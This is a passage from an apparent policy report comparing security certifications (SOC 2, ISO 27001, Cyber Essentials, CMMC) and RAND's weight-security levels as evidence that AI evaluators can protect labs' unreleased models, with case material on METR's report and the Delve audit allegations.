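- New employees complete security training within 30 days of hire, and everyone repeats it at least once a year.
- It reviews who has access to what every quarter.
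- It keeps security logs for at least a year.

The three-day promises appear only in METR's description of its system. In the separate list of controls, the rule on leavers requires METR to remove access "within SLAs", meaning within whatever deadline it has set, and the patching rule gives no number of days. This could matter in a later Type 2 examination, where the accountant would test the listed controls. If METR changed its deadline for leavers from three days to ten, the listed control would still be true. METR also commits to penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, but no listed control mentions them.

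Amazon Web Services hosts the platform, and Insight Assurance excluded Amazon's controls from its audit. METR relies on Amazon to guard the data centres and destroy old hardware, and reviews Amazon's SOC 2 report every year. METR treats the criterion on physical access, CC6.4, as entirely Amazon's responsibility. The list of controls therefore doesn't cover who can enter METR's own office, where its researchers might discuss an unreleased model.

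Insight Assurance gave a clean but conditional opinion. It concluded that the controls were suitably designed to provide reasonable assurance that METR would meet its commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date" and if Amazon carried out its share of the controls. The accountant had to confirm that METR had put the described system in place, but it didn't test whether METR had closed anyone's account within three days. These conditions are normal for a Type 1 report and don't indicate a weakness specific to METR.

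Some of the controls don't fit METR well. One requires it to delete customers' confidential data when they "leave the service", although only METR uses the platform. This wording probably comes from a template for software companies, since METR lists the compliance platform Vanta among its tools. A lab would have to interpret "customer data" to mean its unreleased model's answers. The description is more helpful because it has a category for sensitive data from collaborators, such as the performance, identity or existence of prerelease models. METR protects this data at least as strictly as its own.

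### What a lab would not learn from it

In February 2026, METR published its own account of how it protects confidential information. Comparing it with the SOC 2 report shows how much an accountant's opinion can leave out.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and begins the names of chat channels and documents with the level. When a lab gives it access to a non-public model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people know which model it is, and they say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer. Only the researchers evaluating that model can query it or read its answers. They also work in a secret copy of METR's code that nobody else can open.

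New staff get one-to-one training in which they practise not answering awkward questions about confidential work. METR also warns them about easy mistakes: calendar entries can show up on the display outside a meeting room, conversations can carry through thin walls, and bets on public prediction markets can give away inside knowledge. Confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model also helps others work out which models it does have. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong.

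| Concern | SOC 2 report (August 2025) | METR's own account (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | A unique username, a password, a second factor "and/or" SSH keys | Only FIDO2, a standard that resists fake login pages; for most services, only from approved devices |
| Harmful software | Anti-malware tools on systems that attackers commonly target | A list of permitted programs; METR's computers run nothing else |
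| Reading a model's answers | Access according to job role | Access only for people on that model's evaluation |
| Codenames and silos | One mention, as examples of methods METR has used | Rules for every non-public model |
| Spotting intruders | Intrusion detection and a tool for managing logs | Logs from most platforms in one system; unresolved alerts escalate after 12 hours |
| Talking too much | Confidentiality agreements and training | Mock questioning, standard answers and a log of slips |

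The entries in the middle column would be true of many organisations, including some with much weaker security than METR's. An organisation that lets people log in with a password and a texted code could use the same wording as one that issues physical security keys. The measures that appear only in the right-hand column address a lab's fear that somebody at an evaluator will let slip what an unreleased model can do.

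The comparison has two weaknesses. METR may have introduced some of these measures after August 2025. METR's account is also a self-assessment, so a lab has to take its word for the mock questioning, whereas an independent accountant has at least examined the design of the controls in the report.

The gap is partly METR's choice, because SOC 2 lets an organisation add its own controls. METR could add a rule that only people on an evaluation's access list can open its transcripts. In a Type 2 examination, the accountant could then pick ten evaluations and compare each access list with the log of who opened the transcripts. Even mock questioning leaves training records that an accountant can inspect. An evaluator that wants its SOC 2 report to impress a lab would benefit from writing several such controls before the examination starts.

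### Who else has a report

Goodfire, which plans to place researchers at OpenAI, has gone further than METR. According to Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, an independent auditor completed a Type 2 examination of the company and found no exceptions. Anyone can download Goodfire's SOC 3 report, and readers can request the full SOC 2 report. The announcement doesn't state how long a period the examination covered or which systems were in scope, so a lab that planned to send Goodfire a model's activations would have to check that the audit covered the servers where Goodfire would store them.

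METR does not seem to have a Type 2 report yet. In August 2026, it still cited only its Type 1 report in a post about attackers who had stolen one of its keys and probed its systems earlier that year (METR, 2026). METR announced no Type 2 report in its October and early November updates, which concern AI models and labs' safeguards. It may be preparing one or sharing one privately. Other AI safety organisations may be doing the same, since SOC 2 has no public register and a group can show its report to a lab under a confidentiality agreement without announcing it.

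### Time and cost

Most published estimates come from companies that sell compliance software, which have a reason to make traditional compliance work look slow and expensive. Openlane's *SOC 2 (Service Organization Control 2)* puts the work at 6 to 18 months and the audit at $15,000 to $50,000 a year, plus the organisation's own staff time. In Cybernews' *Shrav Mehta, Secureframe*, the head of another vendor claims that traditional work can take hundreds of hours and cost tens of thousands of dollars, though he is describing security standards in general.

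The dates on published reports are better evidence, at least for the final stage. Automation Consultants' six-month test period ended on 1 October 2025, and its report is dated 10 December, ten weeks later. If the twelve-person group needed three months to write policies and set up its tools, followed by a three-month test period and a ten-week wait for the report, it would have a Type 2 report after eight or nine months. A six-month test period would make it nearly a year. The three months of preparation are a guess, and a group that already manages its laptops and accounts centrally might need much less. A Type 1 report has no test period, but METR's was still signed four and a half months after the date it describes.

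A twelve-person organisation may find it harder to spare staff time than money. If the work took 300 hours, it would occupy one person for seven or eight weeks. Much of the work recurs each year, because readers want recent reports and AICPA lets an organisation use the SOC logo for only twelve months after a report.

Some companies charge much less. The compliance website ComplianceHub reports that Vanta sells an express SOC 2 package for around $5,000. It also reports that Delve, another compliance company, cut a price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a penetration test. ComplianceHub argues that nobody can do a real audit at Delve's price.

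### Whether a clean report means much

Critics of SOC 2 object that the organisation being audited sets the boundaries of the system, chooses the categories, writes the controls and pays the accountant. An organisation can therefore promise little, keep its promises and get a clean opinion. Clarence Chio, who runs the company Coverbase, argues that there is a gap between a SOC 2 report and what actually happens inside the organisation.

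An organisation has some freedom in what it promises, but it has to satisfy all the common criteria. An accountant who follows the standards would not accept "we close leavers' accounts within two years" as a way to meet CC6.2, but might well accept 3 days or 14. Two organisations with clean opinions can therefore differ a lot. A lab can see the differences by reading the controls, provided that the accountant did the work honestly.

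In 2026 a scandal cast doubt on that condition. In March an anonymous post, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), accused Delve, a startup that investors had valued at about $300 million, of faking its customers' compliance. The post alleged that Delve produced false evidence and wrote the conclusions of auditors, who then simply approved them. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further claims that the conclusions existed before the test periods had ended, and that controls counted as effective even where evidence of access reviews, logging or incident tests was missing. According to Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), a leaked spreadsheet of several hundred draft reports allegedly showed that 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports had identical text, including the grammatical mistakes.

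Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company collects information from customers, shows it to auditors on a dashboard and provides a draft report. Delve says independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also says the "pre-filled" board minutes were templates for customers to edit, and that reports resemble each other because many companies adopt the same standard controls.

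In April, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blamed the allegations on a malicious actor who, he said, had bought the service under false pretences and stolen data for a smear campaign, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. He also apologised to customers, offered them free new audits, and said Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. None of this proves fraud. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accounting commentator Blake Oliver found the allegations specific enough to take seriously, but he had not verified them.

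Delve's point about templates has some merit, because METR's list of controls also contains stock phrases about customers METR doesn't have, and nobody has suggested that its report is fake. But Delve's reply does not fully address the accountants' institute's position on identical audit work. An audit firm has not followed professional standards if its reports also have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Two companies can sensibly have the same password rule, but they are unlikely to have the same risks or to need exactly the same tests.

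In February 2026, a month before the allegations, the Journal of Accountancy warned that promises of fast and easy reports could erode confidence in SOC 2. Much of the worry is about business ties between audit firms and the software companies that send them clients. KPMG names undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to an auditor's independence in these arrangements. An audit firm that gets hundreds of clients from one platform could lose them all if its audits are strict.

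Defenders of SOC 2 answer that a badly done examination breaks the existing rules, so the remedy is to enforce them. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) argues that a report is valuable only if the auditor's scope, timing, evidence and conclusions remain independent. Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance* advises customers to choose their own auditor and to ask how the auditor forms its findings. This advice is sensible, though both firms sell audits and would benefit if customers avoided the cheapest ones.

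Enforcement depends largely on peer review, in which other accountants check an audit firm's work. Firms in AICPA's programme are reviewed once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The Journal of Accountancy reports that in May 2026 AICPA told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonably short, reviewers may now pick about five engagements from different partners and compare them for copied text and tests. This should catch the crudest copying, but a careless firm could still issue many reports before its next review.

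A lab can make some checks itself without waiting for the reviewers. Marc Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, collected 24,041 peer review records for the vendor Secureframe and found 261 firms that carry out SOC 2 audits, so a lab can often look up the firm that signed a report. It can also look for the warning signs. METR's auditor signed after four and a half months, which doesn't suggest a rush. The report's description names METR's own software and its rules for prerelease models, which could not have come from another company's report. But METR's report is Type 1, so it has no test results, and a lab would have to ask METR for other evidence that the controls work.

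## ISO 27001, Cyber Essentials and CMMC

A lab could ask an outside organisation for a security certificate if it wants more than a SOC 2 report, or if the organisation doesn't have one. The most likely candidates are ISO 27001, which companies use worldwide; Cyber Essentials, a cheap British scheme; and CMMC, which the US Defense Department created for its contractors. No lab has publicly asked evaluators for any of them, so we infer their relevance from what governments and large companies ask of suppliers.

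### ISO 27001

The current edition of ISO 27001 dates from 2022. Its mandatory clauses require an organisation to define a scope, give people responsibility for security, assess the risks, deal with them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. ISO calls this an information security management system.

The twelve-person group would start with the scope, for instance "evaluation of AI models by all staff, on company laptops and in rented cloud storage". Then it would list what could go wrong, such as the theft of a laptop that holds an unreleased model's transcripts. Under the standard, the group can choose its own scoring method. It might rate the likelihood at 3 out of 5 and the harm at 4, multiply them to get 12, and decide that anything above 8 needs treatment. Encrypting the laptops would make a thief much less likely to read the files. If that lowered the score to 4, a manager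 could formally accept the remaining risk.

The group must then compare its safeguards with Annex A, the standard's list of controls. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, 11 of them new, down from 114 in the 2013 edition. The 93 controls cover organisation, people, premises and technology. A lab would care most about a few, such as those on access rights, entry to offices and preventing data leaks.

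### How an organisation can leave controls out

The organisation records the results in a statement of applicability. High Table's *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability* explains that the statement must list the controls the organisation needs, why it needs them, whether it has put them in place, and why it has excluded any Annex A control. The company Thomas has published its own *Statement Of Applicability* (2025), which lists each Annex A control, whether it applies, and why.

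If the twelve-person group writes all its own software, it can clearly exclude the control on outsourced development. It could not plausibly exclude the control on cloud services, because it rents cloud storage. The control on preventing data leaks is a harder case. The group might argue that it has only twelve trusted staff, a leak is unlikely, and software to block file copying isn't worth the trouble. An auditor would check that this follows from the risk assessment and could object if the assessment was careless. But the group's own managers decide how much risk to accept, and a lab whose model was at stake might accept much less.

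High Table, a consultancy, writes that an organisation can get certified with very few Annex A controls. This would be unusual for a group with laptops, staff and a cloud account, but the possibility explains why customers often ask for the Statement of Applicability as well as the certificate. An organisation can also add its own controls. SecAware blog's *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022) notes that the 2013 edition described the annex as comprehensive but not exhaustive. As with SOC 2, an evaluator could therefore add a rule about codenames for unreleased models.

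Scope matters as much here as in a SOC 2 report. Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023) has a fairly broad scope that covers the Dutch company's own corporate information and the customer information in its software products.

### The audit and the auditor

The certification body audits for ISO 27001 in two stages. In stage 1 an auditor reads the scope, risk assessment, policies and statement of applicability, and judges whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. By then the organisation should have audited itself and held a management review, or at least planned both. In stage 2 the auditor interviews staff and samples records, much as an accountant does for a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The organisation must fix any serious failure before it can get the certificate, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan to correct it.

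The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns each year for a shorter surveillance audit of part of the system, and does a fuller audit before the certificate expires.

ISO 27001 certification has no official price. ISO's guidance for certification bodies suggests about six auditor-days for the first audit of an organisation with 11 to 15 people, and about a third of that for each yearly visit. If auditors charge £1,000 a day, which is a guess, the twelve-person group would pay £6,000 for the first audit and £2,000 in each of the next two years, or £10,000 over the whole cycle. The group's own staff time would probably cost more than that.

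The group pays for an ISO 27001 certificate of a page or two that gives its name, the scope and a date. A lab that reads a SOC 2 Type 2 report can see each test and exception, but the auditor's findings for ISO 27001 go to the group, which doesn't have to share them. A lab could reasonably ask for the latest audit report as well as the certificate.

Accreditation matters because any company can issue ISO 27001 certificates. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK or ANAB in the US, reviews certification bodies' files and watches some of their audits. SecAware blog (2022) explains that accredited certifiers have to confirm that a client meets the mandatory clauses, including the one on the statement of applicability. They also must not consult for the clients they certify. Accreditation adds outside review, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest that critics see in SOC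 2, because the client still chooses and pays the certifier. An unaccredited certificate might come from a careful auditor or from someone who has never spoken to the organisation. A lab can usually check whether a certificate is accredited by looking up the certifier in the accreditation body's public register.

### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is much smaller. The British government launched it in 2014 to protect organisations of any size against common internet attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, oversees the scheme, and a company called IASME runs it. It covers five technical controls:

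- Firewalls must protect every device from the internet, and nobody may leave a default password on them.
- Secure configuration means removing software and accounts that nobody needs.
- Security update management means installing fixes for serious flaws within 14 days and getting rid of software that its maker no longer supports.
- User access control means a separate account for each person, administrator rights only for those who need them, and a second login step for cloud services.
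- Malware protection means either anti-malware software or a list of permitted programs.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, the organisation fills in a questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and an outside assessor marks the answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* describes this as a verified self-assessment. The assessor can reject inadequate answers but normally has no way to check whether the answers are true.

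Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same five controls, but the assessor tests them. The assessor scans the organisation's internet connections, checks a sample of devices for missing updates, and tries to get harmless test files past the malware protection. Suppose the twelve-person group states that it installs all serious updates within 14 days, but one researcher hasn't restarted her laptop for two months. The group would probably pass the basic assessment, but a Plus assessor would find the missing updates if the sample included her laptop.

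IASME prices the basic Cyber Essentials certificate by the organisation's size. In 2025 it charged £320 plus VAT for organisations with fewer than 10 people and £440 plus VAT for those with 10 to 49. Assessors set their own prices for Cyber Essentials Plus, often starting at about £1,500 for a small organisation. Both certificates last a year.

Cyber Essentials leaves out most of the risks that concern a lab about an evaluator, including staff screening, office security, incident response and careless talk about unreleased models. It does cover updates, but its 14-day deadline is much looser than METR's stated deadline of three days for critical patches. Still, it addresses stolen passwords and unpatched laptops, which are realistic ways for an evaluator to lose a lab's key, and few other certificates involve an outsider testing the laptops.

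### Whether Cyber Essentials works

The British government's preferred evidence for Cyber Essentials is insurance data. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, a minister said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security, because organisations that have it are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. An earlier figure was 80%, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

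The 92% figure doesn't prove this. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials decade* attributes it to the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate, and it compares organisations that chose to get certified with organisations that didn't. Careful organisations are probably more likely to apply. If careful firms made 8 claims a year per 1,000 firms and careless ones made 100, with or without a certificate, and all the careful firms but none of the careless ones got certified, the certified firms would make 92% fewer claims even though the certificate had no effect.

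The true situation is surely less extreme, since prompt updates and a second login step do stop common attacks. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the certificate from the habits of the people who apply for it. A trial that offered free certification to a random half of a group of similar firms would give much better evidence. Certified organisations are also a small minority. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported in 2024 that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, out of more than 5 million that could. The number of certificates issued has grown since then, and the UK government counted 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to June 2025.

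In 2024 the government also published an impact evaluation that it had commissioned. According to CyberSmart, 80% of respondents to the evaluation's survey agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. This figure reflects the opinions of certified organisations, which had already paid for the certificate.

The minister also made a claim closer to a lab's situation, that organisations that require their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials suffer fewer incidents through those suppliers. But these organisations may also choose and supervise their suppliers more carefully. The insurance data would not show how well the scheme protects a lab's secrets, because a spy who quietly copied a transcript would not cause an insurance claim.

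### NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a more demanding list of requirements, SP 800-171, for private organisations that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI). This is government information that isn't secret but that the public may not see, such as the drawings for a military part. Revision 2, which still applies, has 110 requirements, covering areas such as logins, training, logs, encryption and office visitors. Their purpose is to keep information confidential, so they fit a lab's worries about leaks fairly well. Anyone can download and use the list for free.

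Defence contractors with CUI have had to meet these requirements since 2017, but for years the Defense Department mostly took their word that they did. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports that a 2022 review by the Department's inspector general found all ten research contractors it examined in violation. The sample is small, but it suggests that a lab should not put much trust in a questionnaire that nobody checks.

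The US Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether its contractors meet its cybersecurity requirements. The levels in the next table come from the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary non-public contract information | 15 basic ones | The contractor | Every year |
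| 2 (self) | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The contractor | Every three years |
| 2 (third-party) | CUI | The same 110 | An authorised private assessment firm | Every three years |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programmes | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors | Every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3, the contractor must also affirm every year that it still complies. At Level 2, a contractor that scores at least 80% can pass conditionally if its remaining gaps are of a permitted kind. It then has 180 days to close them, and a second assessment checks that it has. A contractor can't exclude a requirement because it costs too much for the risk involved, as an organisation sometimes can with a control in ISO 27001's Annex A.

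A false self-assessment can be costly. In November 2026 the defence contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had missed security requirements and submitted inaccurate assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government did not allege a specific breach. The risk of such a penalty makes a contractor's self-assessment somewhat more credible than an ordinary questionnaire, but that risk depends on a federal contract. A lab that received a false answer from an evaluator would have to rely on its own contract with that evaluator.

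### The pause, and what CMMC costs

The strongest part of the programme is on hold. Many contractors with CUI were due to need a third-party assessment from 10 November 2026, but on 13 July the War Department (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended this phase and set up a task force to review the whole programme. Self-assessments and the 110 requirements remain in force (Holland & Knight, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, 2026). The pause was still in place on 18 November, when small contractors testified about it in Congress.

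One reason for the pause was a shortage of assessors. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that by December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms for roughly 80,000 contractors that would need Level 2. If AI labs created a demanding certificate of their own, they could face the same problem on a smaller scale, because somebody would have to train the assessors first.

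The other reason was cost. During the rulemaking, the Department estimated that a yearly Level 1 self-assessment would cost a small organisation nearly $6,000, according to DefenseScoop. Its estimate for a first third-party assessment at Level 2 is about $102,000, according to CSIS. About $31,000 of this goes to the assessment firm, and the rest covers the organisation's own preparation, documentation and time.

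The Department's estimate excludes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, since contractors should have met them already. An AI evaluator that had never worked for the government would have to add that cost. The US Small Business Administration estimates the total can reach about $594,000. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company says he was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any fixes, or nearly $40,000 per person. Opponents of the programme have a reason to quote high figures, but even the Department's figure would be a large expense for a group of twelve.

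The programme may come back in a different form. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in October. The options include credit for work done under other security frameworks and a narrower restart, according to *CMMC Pause*, a summary by the security vendor Hive Systems. The Department had approved none of them. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Department's chief information officer also wants CMMC to depend less on assessments at a single point in time.

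### If a government helps decide who gets access

The term "controlled unclassified information" (CUI) covers information that the government owns, or that somebody creates or holds on its behalf. A lab's unreleased model does not qualify merely because it is dangerous or valuable, so most evaluators today have no legal duty to follow SP 800-171.

This could change if a government became involved. Suppose the Defense Department hired the twelve-person group to find out whether a new model could help attack power stations. The results might well be CUI, and the group would then have to meet the 110 requirements wherever it stored them. The same could happen if a lab with a defence contract hired the group as a subcontractor, because the rules also apply to subcontractors that handle the information. For now the group could assess itself. If third-party assessments returned, it might have to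 wait for one before starting work.

The UK government requires Cyber Essentials for many contracts that involve personal or sensitive information. A charity working for the UK's AI Security Institute might therefore need it even if the labs did not require it.

Governments could also influence the labs indirectly, because a lab that needed a defensible rule quickly might copy a government's. The experience of defence contractors gives evaluators some reason to worry about this. CSIS reports that large contractors have demanded Level 2 from small suppliers whose work doesn't currently involve CUI, in case it does later. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by the assessment firm Redspin in which only 23.3% of main contractors said they were relaxing their demands on subcontractors during the pause. Redspin sells these assessments, but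 large contractors do have an incentive to keep their demands, since they get the extra security and the small suppliers pay for it. A lab would have the same incentive when setting requirements for an evaluator.

At the November hearing, two witnesses suggested secure online environments where small suppliers could work with sensitive information without building their own systems to store it. The equivalent for a lab would be to let evaluators work inside the lab's systems, which some labs already do.

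### FedRAMP and ISO 42001

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies buy, usually doesn't apply to evaluators. An organisation that tests models doesn't sell a cloud service, so it has nothing to submit for approval. FedRAMP may still affect which cloud supplier it chooses, since a defence contractor that keeps CUI in the cloud must use a service that meets FedRAMP's "Moderate" standard or an equivalent. One of the allegations against ILC was that it had used a cloud service without making sure the service met this requirement.

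ISO 42001 certifies that an organisation has a system for managing how it develops or uses AI, including the effects on people. Information security is only a small part of the standard, so a group could assess the social effects of its AI tools thoroughly and still keep a lab's transcripts on an unencrypted laptop.

### Comparing the options

The next table assumes a group of about twelve people. Preparation times are rough estimates for a group that already has basic security in place, and costs exclude staff time except where noted.

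| Option | Who checks | Date or period | Hands-on technical tests | Cost | Time to get it | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Accounting firm | One date | Few; mostly documents and interviews | Usually less than Type 2 | 3 to 6 months | No expiry; readers want a recent one |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Accounting firm | A period, often 3 to 12 months | Samples of records and settings | About $15,000 to $50,000 a year | 8 to 12 months | No expiry; usually repeated yearly |
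| ISO 27001 | Certification body, preferably accredited | Audit visits that sample past records | Some checks of systems, rarely attacks | Perhaps £10,000 over three years | 6 to 12 months | Three years, with yearly audits |
| Cyber Essentials | Assessor who reads the answers | One date | No | £440 plus VAT | Days to weeks | One year |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | Assessor who tests devices | One date | Yes | Often from £1,500 | Weeks | One year |
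| CMMC Level 1 | The organisation | One date | Only its own | Nearly $6,000, including staff time | Weeks to months | One year |
| CMMC Level 2, third-party | Authorised assessment firm | One date, with yearly affirmations | Yes, on selected safeguards | About $102,000, including staff time but not the safeguards | A year or more; requirement paused | Three years |

A SOC 2 Type 2 report is probably the best choice for a US nonprofit that works mainly with American labs. American companies know how to read one, and the nonprofit can include controls written for unreleased models. It can use SP 800-171 as a free checklist when writing them. CMMC would make sense only if a defence contract required it.

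A UK charity should probably start with Cyber Essentials Plus. It costs little, takes weeks, and would expose unpatched laptops and weak logins that the charity ought to fix anyway. If a lab wanted evidence about how the charity manages people, suppliers and incidents, accredited ISO 27001 certification would be the next step. An American lab might prefer SOC 2, so the charity should ask the lab before paying for either.

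A university group usually can't certify its whole university, where thousands of students and staff use their own devices. It would do better to find or build a small, separate computing environment and keep all the lab's material there. American universities that do defence research often have one that follows SP 800-171, although they too find the rules hard to meet. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, the university technology association, has asked the Department for more flexible requirements and better access to its experts. In Britain, the group could look for an environment with ISO 27001 or Cyber Essentials Plus.

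The group must then do its work in that environment. According to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle a case about false security claims. The government had alleged that one of the university's labs went without antivirus software for years, and that the security score Georgia Tech submitted did not describe the systems its researchers used.

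## Access to weights and internals

A SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate could help a lab decide whether to give the twelve-person group a key, but the lab would learn little from either about whether the group could protect a copy of the model. The SOC 2 accountant tests whether the group keeps its own promises, and the ISO auditor tests whether it manages the risks it has identified. A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights by bribing an employee or using a software flaw that nobody else knows about, and the group could pass both audits without any defence against either method. CMMC Level 3 comes closest to covering such attacks, because its 24 extra requirements are aimed at state-backed attackers, but it exists only for defence contractors.

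### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for protecting weights is the set of five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at the companies that build the most capable models. They collected 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop the attackers listed for that level.

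| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
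| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's lower security levels (SLs) rely largely on ordinary good practice, such as installing software updates promptly and requiring a second login step. At SL3, RAND adds interfaces that let people use the weights but make them hard to copy. It also recommends that labs keep all copies on a few closely watched systems, let fewer people read them, and run a programme against disloyal staff. For SL5, it proposes completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave. These limits work because the we
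ights take up so much space. A 2-terabyte model would take about 44 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second, but about six months at 1 megabit per second.

RAND's lists of measures are benchmarks meant to help labs plan and to give policymakers a shared vocabulary. RAND doesn't issue certificates or approve auditors. A consultant could compare an organisation with the SL3 list, but there appears to be no recognised scheme for certifying evaluators at SL3. A lab that asked for SL3 would have to decide for itself who should check and what would count as a pass.

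Some labs use the levels for their own planning. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend security in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are. Anthropic's 2025 standard for its stronger models instead described the attackers it aimed to stop, which were criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state operations. An early draft of the EU's Code of Practice referred to SL3. The final version requires labs to state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. That is close to SL3 in substance. A lab that sets itself one of these goals hasn't necessarily reached it.

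RAND's 2024 levels cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. They don't cover the model's architecture, which a person can memorise. The main risk from a group that wants activations, or a desk in the lab's office, is that this kind of information leaks. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to such information, with 44 attack vectors and five "insight security levels". RAND warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some insights. It calls this framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so an evaluator can't get a certificate for it either.

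### Whether an outsider must match the lab

A lab might argue that anyone who holds its weights must be as secure as the lab itself, because thieves will go after whichever copy is easiest to steal. If the lab has reached SL3, the twelve-person group would need SL3 too. The argument depends on several assumptions, some weaker than others.

A stolen copy of a model's weights is equally useful wherever it came from. RAND points out that a thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the architecture to use the weights, and may be able to infer the architecture from them.

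A second copy of the weights adds risk even if both holders are equally careful, so matching the lab's security is not necessarily enough to make the outsider's copy acceptable, as the argument also assumes. Suppose the lab and the outside group each have a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%, almost double the risk with the lab alone. If the group's chance were 10%, the total would be about 12%.

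How long a group holds the copy matters as much as its yearly risk. If the group with the 10% yearly risk held the copy for only one month, it would add a little under 1%, less than a partner as secure as the lab would add over a whole year. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the risk is constant and that the group deletes the copy afterwards. The risk might not be constant, because a patient attacker might break in before the copy arrives.

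A small group could also reach a given security level differently from a lab. The lab has to protect weights that thousands of customers use around the clock, while the group could keep them on one machine with no network connection, in a locked room that only two people can enter. That removes many routes of attack. But the group probably has nobody watching for intruders at night, and a foreign intelligence agency would need to recruit only one of the two people with access.

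Finally, the argument depends on the model being valuable enough to need the lab's full protection. RAND expects that security measures may depend on how much risk a model poses, and it sees no point in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. A lab could give outsiders an older or smaller model for research on methods and keep the newest one to itself.

The argument is strong when an outsider would hold a full copy of a lab's newest model, and the problem is, if anything, worse than it implies. The argument is much weaker when the outsider never holds a copy, as with nearly all the access that evaluators currently ask for.

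### Vetting, clearances and nationality

Computer security doesn't stop an authorised researcher from memorising a secret and telling a friend, so the lab needs to know about the researchers as well as their organisation. A SOC 2 report may show that the organisation runs background checks, as METR's does, but it normally won't show who the researchers are, what the checks found or who else pays them.

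Labs have begun to vet people directly. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the teams that will assess it from inside. OpenAI also lists "conflict disclosures & cool off periods" among its protocols for these teams. A cooling-off period usually means a wait before someone can take a job that would create a conflict. This addresses the risk that an honest evaluator will take a job with a rival, which a criminal record check would miss.

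A government clearance involves a deeper check, which can cover a person's debts, foreign contacts and past conduct. An American clearance normally requires citizenship and a sponsor, and people in Britain can't apply for one themselves either. A clearance allows someone to see government secrets that their work requires, but doesn't entitle them to see a company's secrets, such as an unreleased model. There is no public sign that labs generally require evaluators to have clearances, but a classified test, such as one of a model's ability to help with nuclear weapons, would require them.

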